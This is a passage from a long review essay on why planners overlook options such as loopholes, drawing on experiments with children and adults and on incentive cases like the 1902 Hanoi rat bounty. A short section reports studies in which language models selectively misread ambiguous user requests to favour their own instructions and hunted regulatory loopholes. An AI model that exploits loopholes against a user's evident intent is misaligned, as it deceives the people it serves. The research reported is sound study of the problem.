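The exclusion is both unfamiliar and unpleasant to most teachers, so we can't tell from this example which quality makes them miss it. An experimenter would also need options that are only unfamiliar or only unpleasant.

| Way to raise the average | What familiarity alone predicts | What aversion alone predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring (familiar, pleasant enough) | Teachers think of it | Teachers think of it |
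| Holding lessons in the test room (unusual, harmless) | Teachers often miss it | Teachers think of it |
| Keeping pupils in at break to practise (familiar, disliked) | Teachers think of it | Teachers often miss it |
| Keeping weak pupils at home (unusual, disliked) | Teachers often miss it | Teachers often miss it |

The water jar and chess experiments show that familiarity with one solution is enough to make people overlook a better one, because the better solution had no unpleasant step. People can miss even an ordinary option, such as subtracting 3 from 23, when they have a strong habit of doing something else. The design and Lego experiments are less clear. For example, some people may have disliked dismantling a structure that somebody had built.

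Huys and colleagues' task comes closest to isolating aversion, because participants had to learn the moves thoroughly before they could start. Lavalley and colleagues also tested people's memory of the moves afterwards. Healthy participants answered 96 percent of the questions correctly and remembered the moves with large losses almost as well as the others, so they had not forgotten the moves they avoided.

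However, a person can know every move and still be unfamiliar with a sequence of them. Faulkner and colleagues describe related work in which people broke long sequences into short pieces and reused solutions they had already found. Someone who avoids a large loss early on never practises the sequences that include it, so aversion gradually makes those sequences unfamiliar too. Excluding someone would likewise be unfamiliar to a teacher who has never tried it because she dislikes the idea.

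An experimenter could separate unfamiliarity from aversion by teaching half the participants the best route, including its loss, as a ready-made sequence. If they then used it readily, unfamiliarity would explain much of the avoidance, but if they still avoided it, aversion would be the better explanation. None of these experiments made that comparison or included an option that broke a norm.

*Models of morality* suggests how the findings might extend to norms. It attributes moral judgment to three systems: one searches through consequences, one relies on cached values, and one produces automatic approach or withdrawal. If a distasteful act triggers withdrawal the way a large loss of money does, the teacher would stop thinking ahead at the phone call and never consider the average of 70.

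Lavalley and colleagues report that, among people in treatment for methamphetamine use, those who pruned more were less likely to say they had done something illegal to get drugs. Perhaps they stopped planning when they reached the unpleasant step of committing a crime. But the result is based on 40 people's answers about their own past, and the researchers examined individual questions only after the overall result had surprised them.

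## Experiments on reasoning from a goal one does not share

The teacher who stops thinking when she reaches the phone call is planning for herself, but an official who forecasts what schools will do has to plan as someone else would, possibly a head teacher who cares only about the average score. If the official could think like that head teacher, she should think of the exclusion almost at once. Arbital suggested that people can adopt some goals this way but not others. Psychologists have studied this difficulty in small children, traders and people who had just left the gym, but have rarely asked anyone to come up with a plan.

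### Knowing, predicting and searching

Reasoning from another person's goal takes at least three abilities.

| Ability | Question that tests it | What an official with this ability can do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the goal | What does this head teacher want? | Answer "the highest average, whatever it takes" |
| Predicting the choice | Will she choose tutoring, practice papers or keeping five pupils at home? | Pick the exclusion from the list |
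| Searching from the goal | What will she do? | Think of the exclusion without a list |

An official may know the goal and still predict tutoring because she never compares the scores. She may also pick the exclusion from a list even though she would not have thought of it herself. Only a failure to search can explain why an option is missing from her memo, but most experiments have tested knowledge of the goal or prediction instead.

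Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, found that two-year-olds can predict what a person will do from what the person wants. Children find this harder when they disapprove of the desire.

### Children's views of a wicked wish

In one story, a boy dislikes another boy and wants to hit him on the head with a ball. He throws it, hits him and makes him cry. Yuill, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Children's changing understanding of wicked desires*, asked children whether the thrower was happy or sad. Seven of the ten three-year-olds said he was sad, whether he hit the boy he was aiming at or somebody else by mistake. Eight of the ten five-year-olds said he was happy if he hit the boy he was aiming at and sad if he missed.

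The three-year-olds did better with a harmless wish. When the boy wanted a particular child to catch the ball, six of the ten correctly said he was happy if that child caught it and sad if another child did. Josef Perner's explanation is that young children treat desirability as a fact about the world. They think "spinach is nasty" rather than "I don't like spinach, but some people do". In the same way, they think that hitting someone is bad, so nobody could be pleased about it.

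A second experiment included older children. Ten of twelve five-year-olds and ten of twelve seven-year-olds mostly described the wrongdoer as pleased, and two children called him or her "naughty-happy". All twelve ten-year-olds mentioned guilt, shame or something similar. They still had the boy's wish in mind, since one said that his plan had worked but that he knew he had done wrong. But they assumed that a boy who sets out to hurt someone has a conscience like their own. An official makes the same assumption if she thinks no head teacher could bear to send children home.

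In the third experiment, the researchers asked one extra question before asking how the wrongdoer felt. When they asked whether the boy had got what he wanted, 13 of 16 five-year-olds then called him happy in most of the stories. Only 8 of 16 did so when the extra question was whether he had done a good or a bad thing, and the other 8 mostly called him sad. So a moral question changed the answers of children who were able to reason from the boy's wish. "Sad" isn't a wrong answer, because the boy might feel remorse. Still, if adults react the same way, an official who first asks whether the exclusion is acceptable may then underestimate how much it appeals to a school.

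These experiments are hard to place in the table, because the children heard what the boy wanted and had to work out how he would feel. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022), in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, argued that working out the feeling is a further, harder step. They tested only whether children knew the goal. A puppet called Tom said in a friendly voice that Monkey should tear up Frog's painting. Monkey put it on a shelf instead, and the experimenter asked what Tom had wanted Monkey to do.

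Of the 31 younger children, aged two and a half to about three and a half, 21 passed this test. Only 6 passed a *false-belief test*, in which a boy puts his ball in one box, a girl moves it while he is away, and the child has to say where he will look for it. The younger children did better with wicked wishes, such as tearing up a painting, than with harmless ones, such as hanging a necklace on a stand, perhaps because the wicked ones are more memorable. They may only have been repeating Tom's words, although children of this age usually fail when researchers ask them to repeat what somebody wrongly believed. This suggests that even very young children can know that someone has a bad goal, but find it hard to work out what follows from it.

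### Taking beads from another player

A rival's goal can be unwelcome without being immoral. In *Competition as rational action* (Priewasser, Roessler and Perner, 2013), 71 children aged three to five played a game in which each player rolled a die and put that many beads on a stand, and the first to fill a stand won. Players could take beads from a shared basket or poach them from another player. Both moves helped the player equally, but poaching also set a rival back.

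*The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) found that children who passed a false-belief test poached beads two and a half times as often as those who failed. The link remained after controlling for age, verbal intelligence, self-control and working memory. Very few of the children who failed the test tended to poach at all, even after losing beads to a poacher, according to the University of Warwick's *Will to win forms at four years old*.

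Perner and colleagues explain this with a theory they call *teleology*, which holds that people make sense of an action by asking what there is good reason to do, rather than by first thinking about the person's desires. A three-year-old understands that filling a stand is good, but not that it could be good for one player and bad for another, so she sees no point in poaching. From about the age of four, children can reason within another person's perspective by supposing that the person's goal is good and asking what there would then be reason to do.

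According to the theory, adults, too, usually start from what there is good reason to do. An official who does this will predict tutoring, because a school has good reason to offer it. To predict the exclusion, she has to suppose that only the average matters and reason consistently from there.

This kind of supposing can stay difficult for years. In a story that Perner and colleagues describe, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf and her tall son takes them to his room. Children are asked where the sweets would be if her small daughter had come for them instead. The sweets would still be on the shelf, because she can't reach it. Most children said they would be in the girl's room, and most didn't answer correctly until about age 14. The children changed who came for the sweets but forgot what else would change. Similarly, an official might imagine a head teacher who cares only about the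 average, yet still assume she is as reluctant to upset parents as an ordinary head teacher.

Reluctance could also explain why some children didn't poach in the bead game. Taking a playmate's beads is rude, and these children may have understood the point of doing it. Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021), in *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, separated understanding from willingness in a race between 81 three-year-olds and a puppet called Sticky. In one version, a wheel could stop on a side that gave a stepping stone only to the child or on one that gave a stone to each player.

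When the researchers asked which side each player wanted, the children did modestly better than chance. Those who failed the false-belief test were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But when the children could choose the side themselves, they picked the one that left Sticky behind no more often than chance. They may have wanted to be nice to Sticky, or realised that they could still win in the next round. In either case, a child can know what a rival wants without using that knowledge.

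The experimenters explained the possible moves in both games, and in the bead game they told the children that they could poach. Neither game shows whether a child would have thought of poaching without being told, or whether a child who never poached would have expected it from someone else.

### Starting from oneself

Adults know that other people see things differently, but they seem to estimate another person's view by starting from their own. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that people start from their own perception and adjust it step by step until it seems plausible for the other person. Participants took longer to say that someone else would perceive something differently than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Time pressure made participants' estimates more self-centred, and a reward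 for accuracy made them less so.

This fits an official who begins with tutoring, because that is what she would do herself, and then adds practice papers to allow for the pressure on schools. But the experiments were about perceptions, which people can adjust by degrees. For example, a person who finds a remark very funny can guess that a stranger would find it fairly funny. No series of small adjustments would lead the official from tutoring to the exclusion, because they are different kinds of act.

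Scientific American's *Winnie the Pooh and the pervasiveness of egocentric bias* illustrates the theory with a case closer to planning. Pooh and Piglet want to trap a Heffalump and need to decide what it would like to eat. Pooh suggests honey and Piglet suggests acorns, each naming a food he likes himself. In the most similar experiment, by Morris and colleagues, people cooked for a friend on crutches and mostly thought of foods they liked themselves.

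### Thirst, cold and ownership

People also attribute their temporary bodily states to others. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to expect thirst to trouble the hikers more than hunger.

Van Boven later described such judgments as having two steps, either of which can go wrong. People first estimate how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein studied this with owners and buyers, because people tend to value an object more once they own it. Each side overestimated how similar the other's valuation was to their own, partly because they misjudged how much they themselves would value the object in the other role. These errors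 cost them money when they traded. The official may therefore misjudge both what teachers would do and what she would do if her own school were facing closure.

However, people don't project onto everyone. Bownds (2012), in *We don't project our visceral states*, quotes an abstract describing two experiments by Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. People standing outside in winter overestimated how much others minded the cold, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much others minded thirst. Both effects disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, also identified similarity to the other person as a factor in how far people project thirst.

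This complicates the explanation that people miss options because they project their own scruples onto others. An official would likely project her scruples onto teachers she thinks of as colleagues, but much less onto a head teacher she regards as ruthless. Less projection doesn't necessarily mean more accurate judgment, however. Being cold themselves no longer influenced what participants thought about their political opponents, but this doesn't show that they judged the opponents' discomfort correctly.

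Thirst and cold are also very different from plans. Whether people project their motivations would be more relevant here, but *Goal projection and giving help* (2014) notes that research on projection has paid less attention to this question.

### Taking a perspective or asking for it

Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether telling people to put themselves in another person's place helps them understand that person. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and predicting a partner's preferences. The instruction did not make people more accurate, but asking the other person did.

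These tasks had correct answers and mostly tested prediction, so they don't show whether the instruction would help people think of more options. It might do so without improving accuracy if most of the extra options were ones that nobody chooses. Asking is also less useful when the other person has something to hide. A partner will readily say which film she would like to see, but a head teacher who plans to keep pupils at home has a reason to talk about tutoring instead.

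Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) warn in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* that perspective-taking in competitive settings may call up cynical theories about how others will behave, and that people who expect selfishness may become more selfish themselves. Cynicism might help the official by making the exclusion easier to think of. But if she expected it of every school, she would have been wrong about most of the schools in Chile, where Bennett and colleagues found signs of strategic behaviour in about a fifth.

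### Writing as the other side would

Many people have political goals that others reject. In 2012 Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt published a study in which 2,212 Americans filled in a questionnaire about moral values. Some gave their own answers, and others answered as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Participants correctly judged how liberals and conservatives differed but exaggerated the size of the differences.

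If people had simply projected their own values onto their opponents, they would have underestimated the differences. They seem instead to have relied on a stereotype. People can use a stereotype to answer questions they are given, which is all this study tested, but it can supply a plan only if the plan is part of the stereotype. The stereotype of a ruthless head teacher, for example, may bring to mind longer hours and harsh punishments but not a quiet phone call to five families.

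Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) came closer to testing search by having participants write arguments from scratch. They asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and conservatives to persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Most participants appealed to their own side's values, and very few appealed to their readers' values. This fits the idea that people search by their own preferences even when the task calls for someone else's. But some participants may have thought of the other side's values and disliked appealing to them, and the finished arguments don't show how many.

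The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test in 2011, which he called the *ideological Turing test*. A person writes as an opponent would, and real opponents try to distinguish the result from their own side's writing. Passing requires a good knowledge of the opponent's reasons, but not necessarily reasoning from them. Political opponents, unlike schools that keep weak pupils at home, publish their arguments, so a careful reader can repeat them.

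### Analysts who expect adversaries to think as they do

Intelligence analysts have to predict what adversaries will do. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, described a mistake they make called *mirror-imaging*, in which an analyst fills gaps in knowledge by assuming that another government will do what the analyst's own government would do in its place.

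In Heuer's example, American intelligence agencies had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. In 1993 the South African government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons.

The analysts correctly saw that a bomb would be of little use on a battlefield, but did not ask why else a government might want one. Of the three abilities, they lacked knowledge of the goal, which made the choice hard to predict. They had thought of the option, since they were looking at pictures of it. In this they resemble the teacher who dismisses the exclusion more than the one who never thinks of it. The case also has little to do with moral norms, since the analysts' own country had thousands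 of nuclear weapons.

Heuer's account of mirror-imaging draws on experience and on cases that went wrong. When an analyst correctly assumes that a foreign government will behave like her own, people rarely write a case study about it. The cases therefore show that mirror-imaging happens and can do harm, but not how often it misleads. The assumption may often be the best one available when little else is known.

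### Rivals who do find the move

Children get better at outwitting a rival as they grow. *Competition in Early Childhood* (Keleş, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of children up to age eight. In one study, 118 children aged four, six and eight played a card-guessing game that rewarded deception. The four-year-olds had little strategy and rarely succeeded. The eight-year-olds deceived more subtly, won more often and better understood what their opponent expected.

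Some children even do better against a rival than with a partner. In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions*, children could act in or out of another player's sight. They chose more successfully when the player might steal their marbles than when the two were cooperating. The researchers suggest that children are used to competitive games, or that the threat of theft caught their attention. But according to Keleş, briefly cooperating improved four-year-olds' reasoning about other people's differing desires, while briefly competing did not.

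*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* describes a game played by children from a community in southern Africa. One child knew where a reward was and gave a hint to another, who chose where to look. When their interests were opposed, children mistrusted the hints they received but didn't give misleading ones, so they apparently expected a rival to do something they would not do themselves. This fits Cushman and Phillips's suggestion that people don't consider wrong acts when planning for themselves but watch for them in others. However, the children needed only to suspect a hint, which is easier than working out a rival's plan.

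Adults with experience do much better than this. The chess players in Arbital's objection have an easy version of the task because both sides have the same goal with the colours reversed and choose from the same legal moves. Companies pay security specialists to work out how a thief would break into their computers. The thief's goal is less ordinary, but a specialist has seen many break-ins and can start from methods that worked before. These cases show that people can plan against their own interests, but not that they can do it for a goal they find strange, with no past cases to draw on.

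The official is somewhere in between. Wanting a higher average is easy to understand, and she probably wants one herself, but she finds it harder to imagine wanting nothing else.

### From predictions to plans

The studies of children and adults make it plausible that people reason badly from goals they don't share. The claim that they therefore miss options is an inference, because participants nearly always judged a feeling, answered a question or chose between moves they had been shown. Feinberg and Willer's writers did have to search for arguments, and the cooks in Morris and colleagues' study had to search for dinners. Both groups leaned towards their own preferences, but neither had to consider doing anything wrong to find the best answer. Children's search for loopholes in a parent's request isn't evidence for the claim either, because the children are pursuing their own goals.

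The difficulty may also come from how people search for options. If good options come to mind even when people are looking for the worst one, as they did in Morris and colleagues' studies, an official could understand the ruthless head teacher perfectly and still come up with tutoring.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by dividing people into three groups. The first would play the head teacher and earn money according to the average. The second would earn the same amount for predicting what the players did, without a list of options. The third would make predictions from a list that included the exclusion. If players found the exclusion and unaided predictors missed it, the difficulty would come from reasoning about someone else's goal. If predictors with the list then chose it readily, they could predict the choice and had failed only to search for it. If the players also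 missed it, the explanation would have to apply equally to a person's own goals, as familiarity or distaste would.

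## Experiments in which people do find the loophole

Children who don't want to do as they are told often think of options that the adult overlooked. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that norms keep such options out of mind. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, told BOLD, a website about child development, about telling his five-year-old son that it was time to put the phone down. The boy put it down on the table and kept watching videos.

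An action like this is a *loophole* because it satisfies the words of a request but not its evident purpose. It violates a norm, though usually a mild one, because people are ordinarily expected to do what a speaker meant. The exclusion is also a loophole, because it raises the average without teaching anybody anything.

### What parents report

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. According to the parents, 60 percent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. On average they started at 5.6 years old, did it most at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on a couch, jumped on the other couch.

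These ages depend on parents' memories and on their ability to tell a loophole from a mistake. Some parents said their child had started at two, but Bridgers and colleagues suspect those children had misunderstood.

The survey also can't show how many loopholes children miss, because parents can't remember a loophole that nobody found. Children who used loopholes did so once every few days to once every few weeks. If a child hears 20 requests a day and uses one loophole a week, that is one loophole per 140 requests. The other 139 aren't all missed loopholes, since many requests have no loophole and children are happy to comply with others.

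Adults also use loopholes. *Loopholes*, a later article from the same research group, reports that people exploit them mostly with equals or superiors. It opens with a story from Russia in 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block several thousand marching mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as a blockade, then stayed still while the workers ducked under the horses. They presumably did not want to attack the marchers, so searching for an option that suited their own preferences would have led them to this one.

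### Less trouble than refusing

Bridgers and colleagues also asked 55 adults to read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, disobeyed or found a loophole. The adults expected a loophole to lead to less trouble than disobedience, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They also expected the parent to find a loophole funnier than obedience or disobedience.

*Learning Loopholes* extended this work to more children. In one study, 108 children aged four to nine judged similar stories, such as one in which Bo's father tells him to get in the tub and Bo climbs into the empty tub with his toys. The children thought using a loophole would get a child into more trouble than obeying but less than disobeying. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, the four-year-olds did not yet distinguish loopholes from disobedience.

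Another group of children predicted what the child in the story would do. The physician Chuck Dinerstein reports in *Following the Letter or Spirit* that they predicted obedience 90 percent of the time when the child and the parent wanted the same thing, and 46 percent when they didn't. The remaining predictions were split evenly between loopholes and open disobedience, at about 27 percent each. These children expected other people to break rules when they had a reason to. An official who predicts that every school will offer tutoring does worse than the children did, although they could choose from familiar situations and she may have to imagine a new one.

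Most of these stories are about bedtimes, toys and screens. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (*Skirting the Sacred*, 2023) found that people judge loopholes more harshly when they involve a moral violation. Bridgers and colleagues had already suggested that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her might get into more trouble than if he had kept hitting her. The exclusion is more like the kicking than like the couch example. A head teacher who expects outrage has less to gain from the literal reading, so experiments about bath time may overstate how readily people use loopholes that hurt somebody.

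### Children who have to invent one

In the last study, children aged five to nine had to think of a response themselves. BOLD gives their number as 50 and Scientific American as 140. They heard about a child who didn't want to do what a parent had asked, and the researchers told them to help the child be "a little tricky or sneaky". According to Dinerstein, five-year-olds suggested disobedience more often than loopholes, but by the age of eight children suggested loopholes more often.

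The five-year-olds evidently had no trouble thinking of a broken rule, but they struggled to find a second meaning for the parent's words. In other research, children of about the same age said that stealing would take magic, so they don't treat all violations alike. Far more five-year-olds have disobeyed a parent than have stolen anything, which suggests that familiarity matters as well as disapproval.

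The children were also planning for somebody else. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people can't search for options using another person's goal, because children know from their own experience what it is like to want to skip a bath.

The phrase "tricky or sneaky" is a strong hint, so the study shows what loopholes children can find when asked. The parents' survey is better evidence of what children find unprompted.

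### From the intended meaning to a useful one

Bridgers and colleagues sketched how a listener might find a loophole, and Qian and colleagues (2024) developed a computational account in which the listener infers what the speaker meant and then picks a literal reading that suits the listener's own goals.

The first part comes from models of ordinary conversation. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the simplest listener knows only the literal meanings of words. A speaker chooses words by predicting how that listener will interpret them, and a more capable listener infers from the words what such a speaker wanted to convey.

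Suppose a mother says "Put the tablet down" to a daughter who is enjoying a film. The words literally fit both stopping the film and laying the tablet on the table. The girl considers why her mother would say this. Mothers rarely care where a tablet lies, so she is, say, 95 percent sure that the film has to stop.

She then works out how good each response would be for her. In this invented example, watching the rest of the film is worth 2 points to her, using a loophole loses her 1 point for the trouble she gets into, and refusing loses her 3.

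| What the girl does | Value of the film | Cost in trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops watching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In Bridgers and colleagues' sketch, expecting a poor result from complying can trigger a "loophole search". The girl returns to the readings she had set aside and gives more weight to the useful ones. In the simplest version, she multiplies each reading's likelihood by its usefulness. The intended reading scores 0.95 × 0 = 0 and the unlikely one scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so she acts on the unlikely one.

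She would have no reason to search for a loophole if the film bored her or if she could refuse without consequences. Similarly, *Loopholes* found that people expect others to use loopholes mostly when goals conflict and non-compliance carries a penalty.

In the school example, a teacher who wants her pupils to learn is glad to do what the authority evidently meant, so she has no reason to reconsider the other readings of "raise the average". She might start to if tutoring had failed and the school was about to close. But that would also make her look for alternatives if she had merely been stuck on a familiar method, as the chess players were.

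### Language models given the same tasks

In 2023, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues tested language models on both judging and inventing loopholes (*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*). Many of the models, like people, rated loopholes as less troublesome than disobedience, but only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could produce them. The result is limited to models of that time, but it illustrates how a system can judge an option it would not have generated.

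Newer language models do find loopholes. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), researchers gave models instructions that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request. For example, a user might ask for "some" of a thing, clearly meaning more than one, and a model could give exactly one. Models selectively misread such requests in favour of their own instructions, much as people expect others to do when their goals conflict.

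*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) had a model search old versions of real regulations for ways to profit while nominally complying, then checked whether it had found the gaps that regulators later closed. One such gap let people set up a share-selling plan shortly before a company announced its earnings. The study didn't compare the model with people doing the same search, so it can't show whether models find more loopholes than people do. But regulators had noticed these gaps, in many cases probably because somebody was already using them.

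### Harmful ideas on request

Loopholes are mostly harmless, but participants in studies of *malevolent creativity* have to come up with original ideas that are intended to harm. In *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, participants read about a neighbour who promises to pay for help with renovations and later denies that there was an agreement. They had to list as many original ways as possible to get back at the neighbour or sabotage him. Other stories featured a rude classmate, an inconsiderate roommate and a romantic rival.

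People can think of many norm-violating ideas. *The Effect of Infectious Disease Threat on Malevolent Creativity* gave participants eight minutes to think of secret ways to take revenge on a roommate who kept waking them up. Two raters agreed that 88.8 percent of the ideas were at least slightly malevolent.

These results look very different from those of the search for a bad dinner, in which liked foods kept coming to mind, but the difference may come from what people were asked to report. Morris and colleagues asked for everything that had occurred to people. Participants in the revenge task were asked only for answers, so they may have thought of apologies and earplugs without listing them.

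The task also makes harming the roommate the objective, so cruel ideas are the obvious ones. A teacher who wants a higher average, by contrast, has to discover that doing something unkind would help. Participants in these studies didn't have to make that discovery, so a person could be good at the revenge task and still fail to think of the exclusion.

*The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* comes closer to testing whether norms affect the search. Participants had five minutes to help a man called Ming take revenge on someone who had broken his computer and left without apologising. Moral emotions reduced performance, which the researchers measured by adding together standardised scores for the number of ideas, their originality and their harmfulness. A lower total could therefore mean fewer ideas or milder ones. The written lists also can't show whether moral emotions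 kept ideas from coming to mind or made people reluctant to write them down.

Thinking of a harmful idea is very different from using it. In *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025) point out that research has focused almost exclusively on how people generate such ideas, rather than on whether they value, endorse or carry them out. An official who could list twenty cruel ways to raise a school's average would still need to work out which ones the school would use.

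### Leaving out what nobody wants

People usually receive a stated objective as a request, and they are very good at understanding what the requester means. All this evidence makes it more plausible that many planners leave an option out because it is plainly unwanted, like the teacher who assumed the authority wasn't asking for that sort of thing.

That teacher had thought of the exclusion. If Bridgers and colleagues are right about the trigger, cooperation could also stop a teacher from thinking of it, because she never goes back to the literal wording. Her dislike of the exclusion would then play no part in her overlooking it.

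This account is better than preference-filtered search at explaining why people overlook options they don't dislike. Suppose an editor asks a colleague to cut a twelve-page article to ten pages. Smaller print would do it, and hardly anybody has strong feelings about print size, yet the colleague will probably start deleting sentences. A student facing a ten-page limit thinks of smaller print at once. Both know that shrinking the print doesn't serve the purpose of the limit, but only the student has a reason to look for a way around it.

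It also explains more simply why people produce so many cruel ideas when a researcher asks for them. If a low opinion of cruelty kept such ideas from coming to mind, changing the instructions should help only a little, because the opinion stays the same. If people normally leave cruelty out because nobody asked for it, asking should be enough. The revenge stories complicate this, since they also give people a reason to be angry.

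Cooperation explains much less about the experiments on which options come to mind. The people planning dinner after imaginary dental surgery understood what was wanted, but unsuitable foods still came to mind. Cooperation also doesn't explain why earlier points affected which months people thought of. And the hurried participants who called it impossible for Josh to sell his car weren't following anyone's request.

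The idea that people know about an option and politely leave it out also doesn't easily explain why they are surprised when someone else uses it. They might be surprised that anyone would stoop to it, rather than that it exists, and "I never thought they would do that" can mean either. But officials who are surprised by the people they pay usually wrote the objective themselves, so they weren't interpreting anyone's request and can't have left the option out as a courtesy. They may still have assumed that everyone else would read the objective as they meant it.

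### A preference that the rule's author lacks

Defenders of preference-filtered search can accept nearly all of these findings. On their account, the boy with the phone found the loophole because he was searching for a way to keep watching. His father had no such wish, so he didn't think of the table when he chose his words. The father was surprised because each of them searched by his own preferences, and these differed. Yudkowsky gave much the same reply about the slave owners.

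This reply works well for children and for schools with money at stake. It is less convincing when people invent loopholes for a child in a story or plan revenge for Ming, because they have nothing personal to gain. Defenders could answer that people briefly adopt the character's wishes. But then preferences limit the search only until somebody suggests a different point of view, as Arbital had already conceded about chess players.

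The reply also becomes untestable if every discovery counts as proof that the finder had a suitable preference. To test it, researchers would have to measure what people want before the search begins, or create the preference themselves, as Morris and colleagues did by assigning points to months.

Researchers could then compare teachers who are equally fond of their pupils and equally opposed to the exclusion, half working for an authority they trust and half for one whose targets they resent. If teachers overlook the exclusion because they are cooperating with the authority, the resentful ones should think of it sooner, if only to point out how foolish the target is. If they overlook it because of how they feel about the exclusion, both groups should be equally slow.

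## Records of incentive schemes and machine-learning objectives

Historians, auditors and computer scientists have recorded many cases in which someone wrote an objective and another party, human or machine, found an option the writer had not planned for. When the people an official pays surprise her in this way, politeness can't explain why the option was missing from her plans. These cases are more realistic than experiments about dinners, but the records usually begin with the result and rarely show whether the writer never thought of the option or thought of it and took the risk.

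### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi was afraid of plague. Rats were breeding in the sewers it had recently built under the French quarter and climbing into houses through the toilets. The government hired Vietnamese workers to go into the sewers and kill them. The workers killed 20,114 rats on 12 June, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, but the rats bred faster than the workers could kill them. So the government offered everyone in the city one cent for each rat's tail.

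The government asked for rat tails because civil servants didn't want to handle thousands of corpses. The stated objective was now to deliver tails, which didn't require killing the rats. Catchers earned 2 cents for the tails of a pair of rats whether they killed the animals or let them go, and a released pair could produce 35 to 70 young a year, each with a tail worth another cent. Breeding rats at home was better still because the breeder didn't have to catch them.

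The historian Michael Vann described Hanoi's rat hunt to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. After three months, officials discovered that local people were farming rats and releasing others without their tails. Smugglers were also bringing rodents into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. Vann published *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* in 2003 and later wrote a book on the episode.

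Accounts differ on how the officials found out. Vann told Freakonomics, a podcast about economics, that a health official came across a rat farm in a village just outside the city. According to Saigoneer, officials were already suspicious because the plague was not receding, and then people saw rats without tails around the city. Both accounts may be true, but neither mentions any check set up in advance to catch fraud, so the officials apparently had none.

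Vann says the French were furious at being outsmarted, but their anger doesn't show whether they had failed to imagine rat farms or had expected some cheating and got far more. A memo or minutes from before the bounty might show which, but none is mentioned in the interviews. The file that started Vann's research contained only about a hundred forms with daily totals of dead rats, and he spent two decades piecing together the rest from other archives. The interviews are also inconsistent about whether the highest totals came from the hired workers or from the bounty. If they came from the bounty, the count of 20,114 may include rats that were still alive.

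The rat farmers may not have broken their own norms. The French considered the scheme fraud, but people who had watched a foreign government take over their city may have seen nothing wrong with cheating it. If so, Yudkowsky's argument would explain why they thought of breeding rats before the officials did. Familiarity with raising animals for money explains this equally well, since many of the breeders were farmers.

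### Cheating that the staff expected

A very similar bounty in the United States surprised its staff much less. In 2007 Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed there. Producer Katherine Wells investigated the scheme for Freakonomics. A local meat processor told her that callers had asked him to save tails for them. Another processor had heard of people buying piglets, which cost $5 or $10, just for the tails.

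Wells asked two members of the base's conservation staff whether they had worried about this. "Obviously everybody thinks about that," said the biologist Mark Thornton. His colleague Gregory Brooks said some rule-breaking is expected with any bounty. The base also required a form stating how, when and where each pig had died, and some answers were hard to believe. One hunter claimed 30 pigs in two weeks on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks.

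The base paid about $125,000 over three years, or roughly 3,100 tails at $40 each. Most people Wells spoke to thought the cheating was limited. If so, allowing it may have cost less than policing it. A scheme's designer can leave an option open on purpose, so an open option doesn't show that the designer overlooked it.

People at Fort Benning were puzzled that the number of pigs went up. A drought had ended, which gave the pigs more to eat. The base had also given hunters cafeteria leftovers, including steaks and dinner rolls, to attract pigs, and well-fed pigs have more young. The staff had foreseen that dishonesty could make the scheme fail, but whoever approved the free food seems to have missed that feeding the pigs, which violates no norm, could do so too.

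The same podcast describes a traffic rule in Bogotá that bans cars from the road on certain days according to the last digit of the licence plate. The penalties for fake plates are apparently stiff enough to deter most drivers, but many people legally bought a second car whose plate ended in a different digit. Here too, the authorities were better prepared for fake plates than for second cars. When Mexico City tried a similar rule, total driving increased.

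If norms kept options out of mind, we would expect the opposite in both places. But the evidence is thin. The Fort Benning staff were speaking after the event, had doubted the bounty from the start, and may not have designed it. Governments punish fake plates for many reasons unrelated to traffic. Thinking about cheats is also part of an official's job, which fits Cushman and Phillips's suggestion that people watch for wrongdoing by others even when they would not consider it themselves.

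### The four-hour target

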